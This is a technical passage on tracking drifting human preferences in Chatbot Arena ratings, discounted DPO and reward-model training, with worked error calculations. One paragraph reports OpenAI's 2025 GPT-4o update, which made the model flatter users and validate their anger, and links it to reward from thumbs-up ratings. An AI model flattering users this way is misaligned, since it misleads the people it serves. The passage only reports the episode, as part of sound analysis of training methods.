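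These weights depend on how often a pairing occurs, not when, but they can still raise the average age of the votes behind a rating. Suppose a current model was compared with one opponent 4,000 times last month and with another, since retired, 400 times two years ago. If the weights make the two pairings count equally, the weighted mean age of the model's votes rises from about three months to just over a year.

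### Fixed models, changing voters

A win rate depends on the voters and the prompts as well as the two models. Even if the models don't change, pooling is justified only if the voters and prompts are stable too.

A shift in the mix of prompts can change which model leads, even if the models and voters' preferences stay the same. Suppose model A wins 60% of coding comparisons against model B and 45% of writing comparisons. If coding grows from 20% to 40% of the prompts, and writing makes up the rest, A's overall share of wins rises from 48% to 51%.

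There is some evidence that voting patterns are stable. Chen and colleagues found no trend in the decisive votes of 2024 between fixed models. In 2023, GPT-4's March version scored 49 points higher than its June version on the LMSYS site. The site had retired the March version at the end of June, so a change in users could have caused the difference. LMSYS checked this by bringing the March version back, and after 1,000 new votes it was still performing well. Such a check measures changes in the voters directly, but 1,000 votes leave a random error of about 11 points, so it could miss a small shift.

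Later evidence suggests the opposite. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports more coding and hard prompts and fewer creative-writing prompts in data from April to July 2025. A fall in instruction-following prompts was mostly an artefact of a new classifier. More importantly, a redesigned site let users continue a conversation after voting and then vote again, with the previous winning answer as context. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The weight given to style stayed fairly stable over time.

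In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into comparisons. These chats have longer and harder prompts, and their votes favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each of these two biases to the fit instead of discounting older votes. This is the better remedy when the cause is known and recorded, because every vote can still count, but it can't correct for changes that nobody has recorded.

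Arena doesn't always count old and new votes equally. If a model was first tested anonymously, its score stays "preliminary" until it receives enough votes after release, because prompts and votes may change. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since 1 July. Arena gives no reason in the changelog, but the effect is the same as choosing a window by hand. In a separate note on its scoring methods, Arena says that an online score, unlike a batch score, adapts when the data change, but that only a batch score converges when the true value is fixed.

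The operators' stated reason was therefore incomplete, though pooling may still have been the right choice. With K = 4 the noise was clearly large, and no one has shown that voters' preferences drifted enough to outweigh it. The case for pooling is weaker for the years since 2025, because the site has changed how it collects votes more than once, and the number of votes has grown, so smaller shifts now matter.

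### Reward models trained in date order

Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has also ranked models with reward models built on millions of its users' preferences. Developers usually train such models the way Elo updates ratings, by gradient steps on the Bradley-Terry likelihood, with the learning rate in place of K. Shuffling the comparisons gives a result close to a pooled estimate, but a single pass in date order at a constant learning rate gives a discounted estimate, even though the loss function weights every comparison equally.

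Near equality, a reward model with a single adjustable gap and a learning rate of 0.01 has a forgetting rate of 0.01/4, or 0.0025, per step. With one comparison per step, the lag is about 400 comparisons, or four days in the running example, so the model estimates recent preferences. If the developer keeps the same learning rate but averages the gradient over batches of 64, the 10,000 comparisons provide only 156 steps. The final estimate then keeps 68% of its starting value, so the model is barely trained, much like the FIFA ratings.

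Changing the learning rate during training also changes how much weight each comparison gets. If the forgetting rate falls as 1/t, where t is the number of comparisons so far, the updates compute a running average, which is a pooled estimate. Chess federations move partway toward pooling by lowering K for experienced players. A common schedule in machine learning reduces the learning rate to nearly zero by the end of training. If the comparisons are processed in date order, the newest ones then have almost no influence, so the estimate lags further behind the present.

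A large neural network also has no single forgetting rate. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained language models on one set of preferences and then another, using direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. After training for harmlessness and then for helpfulness, the margin by which the model favoured harmless answers fell from 0.925 to 0.707. In other settings the earlier preferences held steady or improved. The second stage used a different criterion rather than newer judgments on the same one, so drift may not cause a loss of the same size, but forgetting under drift is probably uneven too.

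*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports better retention in reward models that a company updated with successive batches of production data. Each update improved accuracy on the newest batch. Accuracy on earlier batches stayed the same or rose slightly, probably because those batches remained in the training set. Before an update, the models correctly predicted only 50–60% of the choices in later batches. Preferences may have drifted, or the new batches may just have contained unfamiliar prompts and answers.

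## Training on discounted preference data: methods and experiments

A developer who trains on comparisons in date order discounts the old ones as a side effect. Son and colleagues (ICML 2025) build on direct preference optimisation (DPO) and put the discount into the loss function instead. The developer can then shuffle the comparisons as usual and choose how quickly old ones lose weight.

### How DPO works

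Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a language model for high-scoring responses and penalises it for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before preference training. This trade-off has an exact solution. Rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(A) = τ ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)] + constant

Here π(A) is the probability that the trained model produces response A, π_ref(A) is the reference model's probability, and τ is the strength of the penalty. The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in the reward gap:

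θ = τ ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − τ ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)]

DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and adjusts the language model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

Errors in the estimated gap have large effects when τ is small. Suppose the true gap is 0.5 logits and τ is 0.1, the value in Son and colleagues' language-model experiments. The trained model's odds of producing A instead of B should be 148 times the reference model's odds. The pooled estimate in the running example, a gap of 0, would leave those odds unchanged.

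### The discounted loss

Son and colleagues call their version non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. If a rater answered at time step t and the present is step T, the loss from that comparison is multiplied by a discount:

loss = −Σ γ^(T−t−1) ln P(recorded choice)

The newest comparisons, from step T−1, have weight 1, those from the step before have weight γ, and so on. When γ is 1, this is ordinary DPO. The discount adds almost no computation to training, but it requires a date for every comparison.

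During training, each comparison affects the model in proportion to its discount times the probability the model currently gives to the rejected option. An old comparison can therefore still outweigh a new one. If an old comparison has a discount of 0.2 and the model gives the recorded choice only a 10% chance, the product is 0.18. For a new comparison with a discount of 1 that the model already predicts with 90% confidence, it is 0.1.

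The weights in this loss don't add up to 1. With γ = 0.95 and 100 time steps containing equal numbers of comparisons, they average about 0.2, so the overall gradient is much smaller than in ordinary DPO and training can take longer. In their synthetic experiments, Son and colleagues rescaled the gradients to correct for this and also tested a sliding-window version, SW-DPO, which trains only on comparisons from the latest w steps.

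### What the theory guarantees

The theory covers a simplified language model whose reward for a response is a weighted sum of d fixed features. Preferences drift when the true coefficients of those features change. Like Cheung and colleagues, Son and colleagues limit the total distance the coefficients move over the T steps to a known number, B_T, called the variation budget. They don't assume any pattern of drift within that limit.

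The guarantee concerns regret, which is how much less reward the trained model earns, on average, than the best model for preferences at step T. The proof splits the error in the estimated coefficients into two terms:

- The learning term comes from having a limited number of random answers.
- The tracking term comes from answers that reflect earlier coefficients.

These correspond to random error and lag. Let M = 1/(1−γ) be the memory in time steps. If every step has about the same number of comparisons, and we leave out constants and logarithms, the bound on regret is

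√(d/M) + √d · M · B_T/T

The first part falls as the memory gets longer. The second is proportional to the memory times the average drift rate, B_T/T, just as the bias of a discounted estimate is the mean age of its data times the drift rate.

The paper sets γ = 1 − (B_T/(dT))^(1/2), which gives a memory of (dT/B_T)^(1/2) steps. With this choice, regret is at most of order d·B_T^(1/2)·n^(−1/4), where n is the total number of comparisons. If the total drift stays fixed while the dataset grows, halving this bound takes sixteen times as many comparisons. Without drift, standard methods have an error of order n^(−1/2).

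### Why the memory follows a different power

Under steady drift, the best memory varies as the −2/3 power of the drift rate, while the memory in NS-DPO's formula varies as the −1/2 power. If the drift rate doubles, the best memory becomes 37% shorter and NS-DPO's becomes 29% shorter. The variation budget doesn't cause this difference, because choosing M to minimise the regret bound above also gives a memory proportional to (T/B_T)^(2/3). The bound then falls as n^(−1/3), faster than the rate in the NS-DPO paper.

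The half power comes from a separate step in the proof, which needs the discounted comparisons to contain enough information about every feature. The paper's condition for this requires a memory of at least order √(dT). The chosen γ meets the condition when the budget stays fixed, but so does the longer memory with the 2/3 power once T is large. The half power is therefore one choice that makes the proof work, and the paper doesn't show that it is the best.

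The budget assumption limits how much preferences change, but not when. If they stay fixed until step T−1 and then change by the full budget in the final step, no comparison in the dataset reflects the change, so no method can learn it. Yet the bound still shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The proof adapts its tracking argument from bandit problems, where regret adds up over all rounds and a sudden change adds regret only until the algorithm adjusts. Here only the regret at step T counts. One inequality in the proof holds if the drift is spread evenly over the steps but fails if it is concentrated just before T. The guarantee is therefore safest for nearly steady drift, where the 2/3 power is the better choice.

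The formula also describes how memory should scale, but its output shouldn't be used directly as a setting. It gives γ = 0.9 per day in the running example, which has one parameter, 100 days and a total drift of 1 logit. The effective sample size is then 19 days of data, about twice the best length of 9.3 days, and the typical error is about 0.105 logits instead of 0.080. If the developer counts time in hours, T becomes 2,400 and the memory M shrinks from 10 days to 2, although the data and the drift are the same. This happens because the formula treats the number of comparisons per step as a constant, and redefining the step changes that constant.

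### The synthetic experiment

Son and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with eight reward coefficients, sixteen possible responses, and 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The coefficients stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually between steps 34 and 66, and then stayed at their new values. They then tested the trained model on 100 new comparisons at step 101 and measured reward accuracy, the share of test pairs for which the model's implied reward is higher for the right response. They averaged the results over ten runs.

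The table gives the weight that each method puts on the 34 steps after the drift ended, and its effective sample size.

| Method | Weight on steps 67–100 | Effective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled (ordinary DPO) | 34% | 2,000 |
| Window, w = 50 | 68% | 1,000 |
| Window, w = 33 | 100% | 660 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | 97% | 380 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.7 | Nearly 100% | 113 |

Ordinary DPO was the least accurate. The windowed and discounted versions reached about the same accuracy from the same data, but discounting took fewer training steps, even compared with the 33-step window, so its advantage was in computation. Son and colleagues suggest that discounting trains faster because it still uses the older comparisons. This explanation seems weak, because at γ = 0.9 the comparisons from before step 67 have only 3% of the weight.

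The discounted version's accuracy stayed above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, and at higher values of γ the method came to resemble ordinary DPO. At γ = 0.5 the effective sample is only about 60 comparisons, and the fact that so few were enough suggests that the task was easy. Accuracy is also a lenient measure, because it depends only on whether the estimated reward gap has the right sign. An estimate of 0.1 counts as correct even when the true gap is 2.

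A ten-step window ended up about as accurate as a 33-step window but trained more slowly, and windows long enough to include steps from the drift did worse. Son and colleagues conclude that discounting is less sensitive to its setting than windowing is. The two sets of results aren't fully comparable, because they plot the window results as a shortfall in the training objective but describe the discounted results by accuracy.

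### Switching the labels on a language model

The language-model experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023, by training a small set of added weights. One experiment used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses. Son and colleagues assigned 10,000 comparisons at random to 100 time steps and used two existing reward models to choose the preferred response in each comparison. PairRM labelled the comparisons before a change point at step 51, 66 or 81, and ArmoRM labelled those afterwards, as well as the 500 test comparisons. The researchers also varied the share of training pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, using values from 50% to 100%.

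When the old and new labels disagree on every pair, the change is an exact reversal, and the weights predict what each method will learn. The table shows the share of each method's weight that falls on the new labels and the gap that a single-parameter fit would give. A positive gap favours the response that ArmoRM prefers.

| Change at step | New labels' weight, pooled | Fitted gap, pooled | New labels' weight, γ = 0.95 | Fitted gap, γ = 0.95 |
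|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 0.00 | 93% | 2.56 |
| 66 | 35% | −0.62 | 84% | 1.65 |
| 81 | 20% | −1.39 | 65% | 0.60 |

When the preference changes at step 51, the pool contains equal numbers of opposite labels, so it provides no information about which response is better. When the change comes later, the pooled fit learns the old preference. The discounted fit favours the new preference in all three cases, but less strongly when the change is later.

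The results followed this pattern. Discounted training with γ = 0.95 kept its accuracy above 50% throughout, while ordinary DPO failed to learn the current preferences when nearly all the labels changed. In this experiment and a similar one on another dataset, the methods differed by up to 20 percentage points when the change was strong and late. Discounted training would also have failed if the change had come at step 88 or later, because the new labels would have had less than half of its weight too.

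Pairs on which the reward models agree help both methods. If half the pairs change their label at step 81, the present labels match 60% of the pool's weight and 82% of the discounted weight, so both fits should favour the present labels. If 90% change, the figures are 28% and 68%. Son and colleagues report that the two methods performed alike when at most 70% of the labels changed. If 70% change at step 81, however, the figures are 44% and 75%, which should have produced a visible difference. The weights therefore don't fully explain how a large model generalises from mixed labels.

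### The control without drift

When preferences are stable, discounting should increase random error. With γ = 0.95, the 10,000 UltraFeedback comparisons have an effective sample size of about 3,900, which makes the random error 1.6 times that of the pooled estimate. Yet NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO when all the labels came from ArmoRM. Son and colleagues take this as a reason to use the discount even when nobody knows whether preferences have drifted.

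The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. The result shows that 3,900 comparisons were enough for this model to get the signs of the reward gaps right on this test. With 500 test pairs, accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a small drop could easily have gone unnoticed. The same γ might give noticeably worse estimates for a developer who has a tenth of the data, or who needs the size of the gap as well as its sign.

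### A discount chosen with the answer known

The other switching experiment used prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, where the more helpful response is often not the safer one. Labels followed a helpfulness score before the change and a safety score after it, with 15,000 comparisons for training and 2,000 for testing. Discounting again beat ordinary DPO and IPO, a related method that also ignores dates, and its lead was larger when the change was more recent. On this dataset, it led even when only 70% of the labels changed.

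Here Son and colleagues set the discount from the date of the change, t_cp:

γ = 1 − ln(100)/(100 − t_cp)

This rule reduces a comparison's weight to about one hundredth by the time it is as old as the change. For a change at step 81, γ is 0.76 and labels from before the change keep about 0.4% of the total weight, compared with 35% at γ = 0.95. The experiment therefore shows how well discounting works when someone already knows when preferences changed. In that case, pooling only the comparisons made since the change would do better, because those 20 steps contain about 3,000 comparisons, while discounting at γ = 0.76 gives an effective sample size of about 1,100.

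### Gradual changes

To simulate gradual drift, Son and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered survey questions about world affairs. They turned the answer shares into comparisons. If 40% of a country's respondents gave one answer and 20% gave another, the first wins a comparison with probability 2/3. The labels followed American opinion for the first 33 steps, then shifted gradually towards German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion, and followed that country's opinion for the last 33. They kept only responses whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries, and tested on questions absent from training.

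The pool is an equal mixture of the two countries' opinions. With γ = 0.95, about 92% of the weighted evidence reflects the second country. NS-DPO reached accuracies above 60%, compared with around 55% for the methods that do not use dates. The difference is smaller than one might expect from the weights alone, probably because the labels are random draws from survey shares and the model had to generalise to new questions.

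Son and colleagues also tried writing the time step into the prompt so that ordinary DPO could learn how preferences change over time, but this made no meaningful difference. A language model won't necessarily learn that preferences depend on a number in the prompt. The test step, 101, also never appeared in training, so the model had to extrapolate.

A second gradual experiment moved the labels from helpfulness to safety over the middle third of the period. NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by more than ten percentage points, and the margin depended on γ. The paper's formula for the middle third swaps the two scores, which would make the reward jump to safety, drift back to helpfulness and then jump to safety again. This is presumably a misprint, since the text and the plotted results describe a gradual change.

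### What simulated drift leaves untested

In all these experiments, preferences stop drifting well before the target date. They are stable for the last third of the period in the synthetic and gradual tests, and for at least the last 20 steps in the UltraFeedback test. A short enough memory can therefore avoid the lag completely. If preferences were still drifting at step 100, choosing γ would mean trading off lag against noise. The wide range of γ that worked in the synthetic test may be largely due to this stable final stretch.

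The changes are also far larger than any measured in real votes. The researchers created them by replacing one source of labels with another, and kept only cases where the sources disagreed often enough. Nobody's preferences changed during data collection. As with Russac and colleagues' simulated reversals, the results can't show how often a developer would benefit.

The kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues offers some evidence from real people, over periods of up to two weeks. For participants whose repeated answers and fitted decision rules were both unstable, the error of models trained on their choices rose over time and was 5–16% higher than for stable participants. Some of these unstable participants had simplified their decisions by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others varied seemingly at random, which might reflect attention or the time of day. A discounted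 fit follows recent answers in both cases, although a developer might want it to follow considered changes of mind and ignore variation caused by fatigue.

### Comparing only ratings made close together

Raters may also change how strictly they judge, and there are ways to deal with that besides discounting. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used ratings from 50 people who watched AI agents learn three simple games. Each person continuously scored the agent's behaviour between −1 and 1 for five or ten minutes. Ji and Chen suspected that standards rise as the agent improves, so that aimless exploration scores well early on and poorly later.

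The method compares ratings only within windows of ten consecutive scores, or about five seconds. Each window gives 45 pairs, and the behaviour with the higher score in each pair is treated as preferred. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the whole range, the pair counts as a tie. The method then trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on all the pairs.

This window limits which ratings the method compares with each other. Unlike the window in SW-DPO, it doesn't give recent pairs more weight than old ones. Suppose a rater scores two behaviours 0.6 and 0.4, then becomes stricter and scores them −0.1 and −0.3 a few minutes later. The better behaviour wins in both windows. If the method compared ratings across the whole session, the worse behaviour's early 0.4 would beat the better behaviour's later −0.1. Taking differences within a short window removes the effect of the change in strictness.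 Chatbot Arena votes have a similar advantage, because the same voter judges both answers by the same standard.

But the method cannot correct for a change in the rater's ranking. A rater who prefers exploration in the first minute and direct progress in the tenth will produce windows with conflicting preferences, and the reward model will average them. Ji and Chen's example could be either kind of change. Discounting would help with a changed ranking, and the two methods could be combined.

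The evidence that standards shifted is also indirect. Ji and Chen show that nearly identical stretches of play received very different scores at different times. Random scoring would produce the same pattern, and they don't measure whether scores for the same behaviour move steadily in one direction.

After the raters left, the agents kept training on the learned rewards. With ratings from the 15 people who had scored best on cognitive tests, Ji and Chen's method beat a model that predicted raw scores in all three games, and it did worse without the five-second limit. With all 50 raters, it did slightly worse than the raw-score model in one game. A version that combined the reward models of many raters did well with both groups. The 45 pairs in a window come from only ten scores, so they contain much less independent information than 45 independent comparisons would.

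### Why developers prefer recent batches

Developers of language models have favoured recent comparisons for years, mostly because the models' responses change, rather than people's preferences. *Llama 2* (2023) describes weekly batches of human comparisons, with new ones gathered from the latest model before each round of training. As the model improved, it began to write responses unlike those in earlier batches. The old labels were still right about the old responses, but a reward model can quickly become inaccurate on kinds of responses it hasn't seen.

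*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds of training in which the reward model used all the preference data available at each round, while DPO used only the latest batches. Pooling makes sense for the reward model if the responses had become outdated but the raters' preferences had not changed, because old comparisons would still help it learn what people value. If the raters' preferences had changed, the older batches would have biased the reward model.

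The more recent *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a similar practice. The method combines responses from many outside models with several from the newest versions of the in-house models, to reduce the mismatch between the training responses and the model's own output. Another language model scores the responses to open-ended questions, so shifting human opinion can't be the reason for the fresh samples.

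*CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's report on its social chatbots, also describes keeping all earlier batches for the reward models while refreshing other data. Meta trained two copies of one chatbot with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test on real users, the copy trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on depth of engagement and 1.6% higher on breadth. This is good evidence for using recent prompts, but the experiment didn't vary the age of the preference labels.

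Its reward models predicted later batches poorly. The one trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 57.2% of the choices in October's batch, 55.8% in November's and 57.5% in December's. Gradual drift should lower accuracy each month, but nearly all the loss had occurred by October. This fits batches with different content better than steadily changing preferences, though accuracy that close to chance has little room to fall further. The developers attribute the compatibility of their batches to keeping the annotation guidelines almost constant. When they adjusted the guidelines after one model version used too many emojis, they changed the labels deliberately and knew the date of the change.

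Fresh feedback can also cause problems. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "fresher data" among several changes that may have contributed together, but doesn't specify whether this included preference comparisons. It describes in more detail a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal and can favour agreeable answers. Those ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked at the time, and reducing the lag wouldn't have made them a better training target.

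### Separating outdated responses from changed preferences

Preference data can become outdated because preferences drift or because the language model's responses change. Experiments can isolate one cause by holding the other fixed. Son and colleagues' UltraFeedback test changes the labels but keeps the responses the same. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the responses change from one round to the next, while a fixed reward model stands in for the human raters and keeps preferences constant.

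The source of the responses can greatly affect the results of training even when time is not a factor. *CroCo* (2026) compared training EuroLLM-9B with DPO on its own responses and on those of aya-3B, keeping everything else the same. Training on its own responses improved on the baseline in 10 of 14 settings, while training on aya-3B's responses gave improvements of at most 1.7 points and often no gain or a slight loss.

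*InCo-DPO* (2025) found that Mistral-Base, a lightly trained model, learned more from a much stronger model's responses than from its own. Two models with more thorough instruction training did better with their own. A developer who discards old batches because their responses are outdated may therefore lose useful examples, especially if a stronger model wrote them.

Old comparisons can become less relevant because raters' preferences have changed or because the current model writes different responses. Discounting by date suits the first case, where relevance depends on when the rater answered. In the second, relevance depends on how closely the compared responses resemble the current model's, and the date is only a rough guide to that. For example, if a developer replaces the model on day 90, comparisons from days 89 and 91 involve different kinds of response, but a daily discount of 0.95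 gives them nearly the same weight.

A developer can tell which cause applies by asking current raters to judge a sample of old response pairs. If the vote shares match the original ones, preferences haven't changed, and the remedy is to keep the old labels and collect comparisons of newer responses. If the shares have moved, newer responses alone won't correct the old labels. Vote shares are a better test than counts of individual reversals, which also occur when preferences are fixed. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new votes on one pair of answer styles, both split nearly evenly, the developer can measure the change in the gap between the styles to within about 0.09 logits, enough to detect a shift of five percentage points.

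## Many reward parameters: thin data and uneven drift

A thousand old and a thousand new votes can show how far one gap has moved. But a reward model scores responses that differ in length, tone, accuracy and much else, so the same votes have to support many estimates at once. The value people place on these features may also drift at different speeds.

### How the best window grows

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features, as in the theory behind NS-DPO. The gap between two responses is then

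θ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d

where x_j is the difference between the responses in feature j, and the coefficient β_j is how much raters care about that feature. Assume that the features vary independently, that each x_j² averages 1, and that most gaps are small. W comparisons then estimate each coefficient with variance σ²/W, which makes dσ²/W in total. With this scaling, the total is also the average variance of the predicted gap for a new pair of responses.

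Let v now be the speed of the whole list of coefficients, meaning the square root of the sum of their squared drift rates. The squared bias is v²W²/4, as it was for one gap, so

mean squared error = v²W²/4 + dσ²/W

The best window is therefore d^(1/3) times as long as for a single gap:

W* = (2dσ²/v²)^(1/3)

The typical error at this length also grows as d^(1/3), the same power as in Barve and Long's limit. The table uses the running example's archive of 10,000 comparisons, over which the coefficients move by a total of 1 logit.

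| Coefficients d | Best window (comparisons) | Best window (days) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 928 | 9.3 | 0.080 |
| 8 | 1,857 | 19 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 4,309 | 43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 9,283 | 93 | 0.80 |

With more than 1,250 coefficients, the best window is longer than the archive, so pooling all the data gives a smaller error than any shorter window, even though the drift is as fast as before. The typical error is still about 0.87 logits, nearly as large as the whole drift.

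The formula holds the total speed of drift fixed. If each of the d coefficients instead drifts as fast as the single gap did, the squared bias also grows by a factor of d, and the best window is again 928 comparisons. The window still has to be longer if each comparison informs only part of the model. For example, if raters spread their 100 daily comparisons evenly over ten unrelated pairs of styles, each drifting by 0.01 logits a day, each pair gets ten comparisons a day and its best window lengthens from 9.3 days to 20.

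A large reward model has billions of parameters, but it starts from a pretrained language model, and training on preference comparisons changes it in far fewer independent ways. The relevant d is the number of those ways, which is hard to measure.

### When a short window has no fit

A short window can also fail completely, because a Bradley-Terry fit that gives each item its own reward, as Chatbot Arena does for language models, may have no unique, finite solution. L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that such a solution exists only if each item has beaten every other, either directly or through a chain of wins. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that this condition is both necessary and sufficient when the rewards are in logits.

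Karlé and Tyagi require the comparisons to link all the items, and the condition fails if they don't. It also fails if raters compared two groups of items but one group won every time. Raising that group's rewards then always makes the recorded answers more probable, so the best gap between the two groups' rewards is infinite. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) warns that a connected set of comparisons isn't enough for this reason. An optimiser will still return numbers when the best gap is infinite, but they depend on when it stopped.

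For example, suppose raters make twelve comparisons a week for two weeks among four answer styles, A to D. They compare only neighbours (A with B, B with C, and C with D), so the fitted gap for each pair is the logarithm of that pair's win ratio, and the gap between A and D is the sum of the three fitted gaps.

| Pair | Wins, latest week | Wins, week before | Gap, latest week only | Gap, both weeks equally | Gap, older week at weight ¼ |
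|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2–2 | 3–1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| B against C | 4–0 | 2–2 | infinite | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| C against D | 3–1 | 2–2 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| A against D | none | none | infinite | 2.12 | 3.25 |

In the latest week neither C nor D beat A or B, so no chain of wins leads from C up to A or B. C beat B twice in the previous week, and including those wins completes the chain. A longer window therefore makes it possible to fit the model again. Discounting does too, because an old win still counts as a link even when its weight is small.

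The discounted estimate exists, but it is unreliable because its size depends on two old answers and the discount the developer happened to choose. If the older week had a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/4, the gap between B and C would be 5.3 logits, and the gap grows without limit as the weight falls toward zero.

Broken chains are common in small windows. If the true gap between neighbours in this example is 1 logit, a window with four comparisons per pair has a finite fit 36% of the time. This rises to 77% with eight comparisons per pair and 98% with sixteen. Larger gaps require more comparisons, because a strong favourite rarely loses.

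Sports leagues have the same problem. In a full round of American football, 32 teams play 16 games, so each team meets only one opponent and a single round can't produce a fit. In *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023) show that one week of basketball games at the start of the 2018–19 season doesn't link all the teams, but a little over two weeks of games, weighted by date, does.

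### Smoothing comparisons before fitting

Bong and colleagues designed their method for drifting rewards to address this problem. To estimate the rewards on date t, they count each win as a fraction that gets smaller the further the win is from t. They add up these fractions for each pair and fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the totals. The fractions follow a curve such as the bell curve, and the curve's width, called the bandwidth, has the same role as the window length.

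A bell curve never quite reaches zero, so every win in the archive keeps some weight on every date. The fit therefore exists for all dates if a chain of wins, drawn from any dates in the archive, links all the items. Bong and colleagues also show that the probability of having no such chain is at most 4N·exp(−N·T·p_min/2), where N is the number of items, T is the minimum number of comparisons per pair and p_min is the smallest win probability. For 20 items, 20 comparisons per pair and a smallest win probability of 5%, the bound is 0.4%.

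For win probabilities that change at a limited speed, the recommended bandwidth, as a share of the collection period, is of order

h ~ (log N / (N·T))^(1/3)

N·T is roughly the number of comparisons that involve each item, so the bandwidth follows the same cube-root law as the one-gap window, apart from the logarithm.

For dates inside the archive, the weights cover data from both before and after the date, so the effects of steady drift cancel, as they do in a smoother. Tian and colleagues prove that if rewards change smoothly, the best bandwidth for these dates shrinks as n^(-1/5) and the error falls as n^(-2/5), where n is the amount of data. These are the same rates as for a local linear fit.

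Bong and colleagues simulated 50 items over 50 dates, with one comparison of every pair on each date. Their smoothed rankings were wrong by 2.29 places on average, compared with 3.75 for separate fits on each date. When they generated the results from a process that didn't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the errors were 5.48 and 10.70 places. Both methods predicted the same share of single results wrongly, 37% in the first simulation and 49% in the second. Smoothing therefore improved the order of the items, but counting correct predictions of new answers would not have revealed the improvement. The simulations don't show how smoothing compares with pooling all 50 dates.

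### Uneven match-ups

The full error bound has another term, δ, which measures how unevenly the items are paired. For each item, take the share of its weighted comparisons against each opponent, subtract an equal share, and add up the absolute differences. The largest total for any item is δ. It is zero if every item is compared with every other equally often. In the four-style example, A is compared only with B, so its shares are 1, 0 and 0 instead of 1/3 each, and δ is 1.33. Bong and colleagues' guarantee that the error goes to zero requires δ to go to zero too.

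This is stricter than necessary for fixed rewards that follow the Bradley-Terry model. With enough comparisons, the estimate of each neighbouring gap in the example would be accurate, and so would their sum. But the proof also has to cover data that don't follow the model, where the fitted rewards depend on which items were compared with each other.

When rewards drift, comparing different pairs at different times can cause an error even if the model is correct on every date. Suppose A and C stay equal throughout while B's reward rises by 1 logit. Raters compare A with B early, when the two are equal, and B with C late, when B is ahead by 1. A pooled fit adds the two gaps and puts A ahead of C by 1 logit. Unlike the earlier pooled estimates, which each matched the true rewards on some date, this one matches no date because it combines gaps from different dates.

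A window that contains recent comparisons of both pairs avoids the error, and so does comparing A with C directly. Direct comparisons also reduce noise. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove an error bound for fixed rewards. The bound for a pair depends partly on the "effective resistance" between its items, calculated as if each comparison were a wire in an electrical circuit. This resistance adds up along a chain of comparisons and falls when more comparisons or chains link the same two items.

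For example, suppose raters make 24 comparisons among four nearly equal styles, A to D. If they compare only neighbours, eight times each, the random error is 0.71 logits for neighbours and 1.22 for A against D. If they compare all six pairs four times each, the error is 0.71 for every pair. Developers who plan to use short windows therefore gain more than usual from spreading comparisons evenly across pairs and over time.

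### The bias from regularisation

Regularisation, the penalty that keeps estimates finite, also pulls coefficients towards zero. Tian and colleagues use a related technique, ranking items by a random walk that has a small chance of jumping to any item. These jumps guarantee a unique answer even when the comparisons don't link all the items.

A penalty of ½λβ² in the log-likelihood reduces a small coefficient to about

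W / (W + λσ²)

of its unpenalised value. It works like λσ² extra comparisons that split evenly. With λ = 10 and σ² = 4, that is 40 imaginary comparisons. For a feature that appears in all 928 comparisons of a window, they reduce a true coefficient of 0.5 to 0.48. A feature that appears in one comparison out of a hundred has only about nine real ones in the window, so its coefficient falls to 0.09. In the whole archive it has 100, and the result is 0.36.

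Shortening a window therefore adds a bias, which is largest for rare features. When a preference is growing, this bias and the lag both make the estimate too small, so the two errors add up. When a preference is fading towards zero, the lag makes the estimate too large, so the two errors partly cancel.

The same thing can happen by accident when a developer adds discounting to an existing training setup. Unless the developer rescales the weights, the total weight of the data drops from 10,000 to about 464 at the discount factor that matches a 928-comparison window. An unchanged penalty is then about 22 times as strong relative to the data.

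Old comparisons can serve as a penalty. In the four-style example, B and C each won twice in the older week. At a weight of 1/4, those votes add half a win to each side, which is the same correction Xing uses to keep estimates finite. The older votes were even in this example, but in general they pull the estimate towards what raters used to prefer instead of towards indifference. If a rare feature has barely drifted, its old value is a much better guess than zero.

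### When only some features drift

Raters may come to prefer shorter answers while caring just as much about accuracy. A single window for both preferences has to be short enough to track the change in preferred length, so it discards older evidence about accuracy that is still valid.

Suppose one of ten features drifts by 0.0001 logits per comparison and the other nine stay fixed. The best single window for all ten is 2,000 comparisons. The table compares this window with pooling and with a fit that uses the best window for the drifting feature and the whole archive for the others.

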